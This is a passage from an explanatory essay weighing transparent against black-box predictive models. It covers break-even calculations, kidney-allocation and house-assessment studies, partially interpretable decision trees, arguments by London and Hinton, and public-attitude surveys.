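Nobody has measured how often models in general have serious faults (p), and the share of faults that inspection catches (d) depends on who is looking. The pneumonia team's doctors questioned the asthma rule, but readable models did not help participants in Poursabzi-Sangdeh's experiments notice mistakes. The formula is therefore more useful for working out what someone must believe to justify a choice than for making the choice. Anyone who picks the transparent model here, and trusts inspection to catch half of all faults, must think that at least one in four such models has a serious fault.

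The calculation also credits transparency with catching faults that other tests might catch. Suppose testing both models on data from another hospital exposes half of the faults in either. Inspection can then help only with the other half. If the two checks work independently, the fault has to be more than 50% likely before the transparent model is the better choice.

Monitoring can remove the advantage of transparency. If the users learn the true outcomes quickly enough to stop any fault after a twelfth of the period, the fault adds 100 errors instead of 1,200. Transparency can then prevent at most 100 errors but still adds 150, so on this ground it isn't worth the loss of accuracy, however common faults are. A delivery company that finds out within days whether its forecasts were right may be in this position. A bank that makes ten-year loans can't find out that quickly, and it never learns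 whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

Transparency can still be worth having for other reasons, such as helping people correct errors in their files. American lenders must also give true reasons for refusing credit, whatever the calculation shows.

### Which errors, and how many

The calculation so far counts every error equally, but in medicine missing a sick patient is often much worse than treating a healthy one. Suppose the transparent model's 150 extra errors are false alarms, which count as 1 each, and a hidden fault would cause missed patients, which count as 5 each. The break-even value of p × d then falls to 150 / 6,000 = 0.025, so with d at one half, the transparent model breaks even at a 5% chance of a fault. If instead the extra errors count as 5 each and the fault's errors as 1 each, the break-even value is 750 / 1,200 = 0.625. Even a certain fault would then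 not justify the transparent model unless inspection catches more than 62.5% of faults.

The asthma pattern was a fault of the expensive kind, which may be the best reason for the pneumonia team's caution.

The loss of 150 errors is only an estimate too. It corresponds to accuracies of 92% and 90.5%. If those scores come from separate tests of 1,000 cases each, the standard error of the difference is

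√(0.92 × 0.08 / 1,000 + 0.905 × 0.095 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0126

The gap of 0.015 is about 1.2 standard errors, so chance could easily produce it. The 95% interval runs from the black box being one percentage point worse to four points better. If it were four points better, the break-even value of p × d would be about 0.33 instead of 0.125.

Scoring both models on the same cases measures the gap more precisely. Suppose that on 1,000 shared cases only the black box is right on 25, only the transparent model is right on 10, and the two agree on the rest. The gap is still 1.5 points, but it is now about 2.5 standard errors. Even when the gap could be due to chance, 1.5 points remains the best estimate of the loss, so an analyst shouldn't treat it as zero. The estimate assumes that future cases will resemble the test cases, and Hand warned that changes in the population can outweigh a lead this small.

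The score used to compare models must also match the decision. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, trained models to identify houses worth at least $645,000 for tax assessors to inspect. The best black box was less than one percentage point more accurate than the best simple model. But assessors could visit only a quarter of the houses, and in the quarter each model ranked highest, 85% of the black box's choices were correct, compared with 78% of the simple model's. For the 21,613 houses in the data, using the simple model would mean about 380 more wasted visits. In the paper's other task, finding pupils at risk of failing, the best black box and the best simple model tied on this measure.

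### Kidneys that are hard to place

A study of organ allocation measures how much accuracy is lost by using a transparent model for an urgent, real-world decision. In 2023, nearly 30% of the kidneys that American surgeons recovered from dead donors never reached a patient. National rules set the order in which patients are offered a kidney, and the kidney deteriorates while they decide. The organisation handling the kidney can depart from that order to place it faster, but then it passes over patients with higher priority.

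In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a kidney would be accepted within its first 100 offers. They set the penalty for keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the queue at 1, and the penalty for taking out an easy-to-place one at 0.5. If q is the chance of acceptance within 100 offers, keeping the kidney in the queue has an expected penalty of 1 − q, and taking it out has an expected penalty of 0.5q. Keeping it has the lower expected penalty when q is above two thirds.

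The researchers used two readable models, a decision tree and a set of 80 rules extracted from a random forest. For each rule or branch of the tree, they calculated a 99% confidence interval for the share of matching kidneys that were accepted early. A model gave a decision only if the whole interval lay above or below two thirds. If one model gave a decision and the other did not contradict it, that decision was final. The remaining kidneys would go to a human expert, though the study used a black box of boosted trees instead.

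| Test kidneys | Share | Average cost, rules | Average cost, black box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both readable models gave the same decision | 79.4% | 0.114 | 0.108 |
| Only the tree gave one | 7.8% | 0.287 | 0.224 |
| Only the rule set gave one | 6.4% | 0.267 | 0.222 |
| Neither did, or they conflicted | 6.5% | passed on | 0.202 |
| All 21,574 | 100% | 0.143 | 0.131 |

The rules decided 93.5% of cases, and the average cost was 9.1% higher than if the black box had decided every case. The 0.143 includes the black box's decisions on the other 6.5%. About two thirds of the extra cost came from the 14.2% of kidneys on which only one readable model gave a decision. By the same figures, passing those kidneys to the black box as well would leave the rules deciding 79.4% and cut the extra cost to about 3%.

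The tree's solo decisions matched what happened to the kidney only 56.5% of the time, even though the method requires 99% confidence, because that confidence applies to the average for a group of similar kidneys rather than the outcome for any one of them. For one group, the interval for the early acceptance rate ran from 49.9% to 66.3%. Because the whole interval is below two thirds, the tree would take all of these kidneys out of the queue, even though more than half of them would probably have been accepted early.

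The readable system does worse by 0.012 units per kidney, or 120 units per 10,000 kidneys, which is equivalent to leaving 120 more hard-to-place kidneys in the queue. If a hidden fault would add 1,200 units, p × d has to exceed 0.1 for the readable system to be worth that loss. Excluding the poorest-quality organs, the test set contained 2,738 kidneys that had been discarded. The readable system would have flagged 1,920 of them for faster placement, and the black box 2,079. Nobody knows how many of the additional 159 would have reached a patient, because the study compares its models with past decisions and not with transplant results.

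In return, people can check 113 rules instead of thousands of predictions. As a trial run, Pollack and colleagues had a language model compare the rules with 20 medical papers and policy documents. It recommended keeping 62, referring 43 to doctors and reversing eight. One of the eight takes kidneys out of the queue when the donor has a good quality score but very high creatinine, a sign of kidney injury. Recent studies suggest that such kidneys often work well.

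This is a promising way to raise d, but doctors have not yet confirmed the eight findings, and reversing the rule may be the wrong remedy. The models predict whether anyone will *accept* a kidney. If hospitals keep refusing good kidneys because of an outdated fear, those kidneys will still be hard to place, and keeping them in the queue would make them more likely to go to waste. The discovery might be more useful to the hospitals that refuse them.

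### Sending only the hard cases elsewhere

The kidney study doesn't choose one model for every case. Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, turn this idea into a general method. They minimise

error + λ × share of cases sent to the black box

where λ is the extra error the user will accept to have a readable decision. Each branch of the tree ends in a group of cases, and the program sends a group to the black box only if that lowers the error by more than λ. With λ at 0.05, a group on which the tree is wrong 20% of the time and the black box 10% goes to the black box. A group on which they are wrong 6% and 4% of the time stays with the tree.

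The researchers expected to have to plan for this while growing the tree. But on 15 real datasets, growing an ordinary tree first and then choosing which groups to send on did about as well on average. They also applied the method to photographs of 200 bird species, using a tree that works from named features of each bird. The method matched the accuracy of an existing concept-based model while giving a full path through the tree for 57% of the pictures. However, the concept-based model was less accurate than an unrestricted network, and the method still needs a network to recognise the features in each photograph.

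Splitting the work this way means transparency loses much less accuracy, because the two kinds of model give similar results on easy cases. It has two drawbacks. People with unusual or borderline cases may have the most reason to ask for an explanation, but they don't get one unless a human takes their case. A narrow confidence interval also doesn't protect against a shortcut. With enough asthmatics in the records, the asthma rule would have passed this kind of check and gone into use, with asthmatics counted as easy cases.

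### Trials in place of explanations

Some philosophers doubt that medicine should give up any accuracy for transparency. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, cite Alex London, who argued in 2019 that a general preference for explainable systems could harm patients. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies mood. London thinks they were right to use both, because experience and trials can establish that a treatment works before anybody understands why.

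Plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, which a series of trials eventually showed to be false. London concludes that a model's accuracy for a particular task matters more than an explanation of how it works. If doctors choose a less accurate model without good evidence of an offsetting benefit, patients suffer missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard defend interpretability against that charge in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (2022).

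London doesn't accept the pneumonia story as an argument for readable models. He thinks the mistake would have been to use the model for a decision it hadn't been tested on. He wants regulators to approve each model for specific uses, as they approve drugs for specific illnesses, after trials that compare it with current care.

A trial shows only that a model works under conditions like those of the trial. London accepts this, and asks for tests in varied settings and repeated checks after the model goes into use. But this limit weakens the comparison with drugs. Aspirin acts on the body in much the same way in New York and Indiana, whereas an X-ray model that relies on one hospital's metal markers can fail when it is used at another. A trial may therefore predict a model's performance at a new hospital less well than it predicts a drug's.

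Sometimes nobody can run the right trial. The pneumonia team could not ethically send patients home at random, so reading the rule alerted them to a problem that no available test could have revealed.

So London's argument is strongest where people can run a trial under the conditions of use and repeat it when those conditions change. For both kinds of model, such a trial lowers the chance that a serious fault remains. Where nobody can run one, people have to rely more on inspection.

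### The robot surgeon

*Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* quotes an argument for black boxes that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, posted on Twitter in February 2020. He asked readers to imagine that they had cancer and could choose between a black-box AI surgeon with a 90% cure rate and a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate, then asked whether the AI surgeon should be illegal.

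Choosing the AI is reasonable given only those numbers. It would fail to cure 1,000 patients in 10,000, while the human would fail to cure 2,000, a much larger gap than the 150 errors in the earlier example. But the cure rate in the question is given as a fact, and a real patient would have only a rate from earlier operations. Suppose the AI might have a fault that would lower its cure rate to 60% at this patient's hospital. The human would then be the better choice only if the chance of that fault were more than one in three.

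The AI researcher Kate Crawford replied by asking about the 10% of patients whom the AI fails. If its training data contained too many white men, it might do consistently worse for other people. A 90% average could mean that it cures 95% of patients in a group making up four fifths of the total, and 70% of the rest. A patient in the smaller group should prefer the human surgeon if the human cures 80% of both groups. In the Spanish-language article *Una dicotomía engañosa y una paradoja ética* ("A misleading dichotomy and an ethical paradox"), the preference likewise depends on how complex the cancer is and how typical the patient is.

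Crawford's objection is a good one, but it is an argument for publishing results by group, which people can do for a black box. An explanation of how the AI works would not give a patient the 70% figure.

The choice also leaves out a surgeon who is both accurate and understandable. Rudin's work raises the question of why the better surgeon has to be a black box. If engineers could build a readable robot with a cure rate of 88.5%, patients would give up 1.5 percentage points for transparency instead of ten, and the answer would be far less obvious. It is uncertain whether engineers could build one, because a surgical robot would have to interpret images, the task on which readable models do worst.

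The human surgeon isn't transparent in the way a short list of rules is, either. Surgeons can give reasons for what they did, but London points out that people often construct such reasons afterwards, and that much clinical judgement is opaque even to colleagues. People can, however, question a human surgeon and hold them responsible. Hinton asked about a ban, which needs a stronger case than one patient's refusal because it would take the choice away from everyone else.

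### What people prefer

Members of the public mostly side with Hinton on medical questions. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) ran two citizens' juries in England for *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, each with 18 people who spent five days hearing experts and debating. The jurors chose among three systems for each of four uses. One was less accurate than a human expert but gave a full explanation, one was as accurate and gave a partial explanation, and one was more accurate and gave none.

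| Use | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney transplants | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Jurors in Coventry said of kidney transplants, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". In recruitment and criminal justice, they put more weight on learning from a decision and finding bias in the system. A rejected applicant can use an explanation to do better next time or to object, while a stroke patient mainly needs the right treatment.

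Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,475 people in Britain and the United States in seven studies. When asked about explanations alone, people rated them as important, and more so when the stakes were high or the AI was handing out something scarce. When people had to trade explanations off against accuracy, they leaned towards accuracy, and did so more strongly in those same situations.

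The lean towards accuracy was modest, roughly a quarter of a standard deviation from the neutral point, and the effects of stakes and scarcity were smaller still. The question's wording may have produced some of it, because the researchers defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes. The scale also ran from an AI that was completely accurate and not at all explainable to one that was completely explainable and "not at all accurate". Few people would want the second, so the answers are weak evidence of whether they would give up a point or two of accuracy.

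Neither study raised the possibility that the accurate system had a hidden fault. The jurors took the accuracy levels as given, just as Hinton's readers did. Their votes are good evidence of how people weigh explanations against correct decisions, but they don't show how often a model's test score is misleading.

### Whether simple models are easier to understand

All of this assumes that people understand a simple model better than a black box. Bell and colleagues tested this in two studies, each with 168 people who worked in education or property. Each participant saw one simple model, either a decision tree or a linear formula, and one black box, with or without a SHAP chart of what had influenced the prediction. Participants also saw which inputs mattered most to the model overall. They then had to predict the model's output for a new pupil or house and name the most important input.

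Bell and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between simple models and black boxes on either task, and participants rated the simple models as more confusing. Many people who saw a decision tree assumed that the input at the top was the most important, which wasn't always true. The researchers suspect that the extra detail overwhelmed people, while those with a plain black box had only a short summary to remember.

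Grote and Buchholz advise caution about such experiments, because participants are usually not experts, have little at stake and have never used the model before. The first concern applies less to this study, which recruited from the right professions. But participants spent only about ten minutes on the survey, and the second task confused some of them. More importantly, people can predict a model's output without being able to find its faults. Someone who knows that past grades matter most can often guess which pupils a black box will flag, but still be unable to notice a fault like the asthma rule.

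The result suggests that showing a formula to busy teachers or assessors will help little. An organisation that accepts lower accuracy in exchange for a readable model should probably also have specialists review the model before anyone uses it.

### Whether the choice needs moral values

Unlike many philosophers, Grote and Buchholz think the trade-off can be settled, at least in some cases, without a moral judgement about which risks to take. They argue that a trade-off exists only if people can't have both things they want and the choice between them is hard. If either condition fails, the matter can be settled on grounds of knowledge alone.

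The first condition fails where a readable model is as accurate as any other, as Rudin's three rules were on the re-arrest data. People can sometimes achieve this by collecting better inputs or building expert knowledge into a network. The second condition fails where one aim clearly matters more. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a black box, but its users want good predictions that they can check by experiment. For now, they have little reason to accept worse predictions to get a model they could understand.

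Both routes are sound where they apply, and they probably cover many ordinary cases, but not the kidney study. There, the readable system does perform worse, and fairness to the people in the queue matters as well as saving organs. The 9.1% depends on the decision to count passing over a patient as half as bad as risking the loss of a kidney. If the two counted equally, the cut-off would fall from two thirds to one half, and a kidney with a 60% chance of early acceptance would stay in the queue instead of leaving it. More data could show how many kidneys each cut-off would save, but not how many saved kidneys justify passing over the patient next in line.
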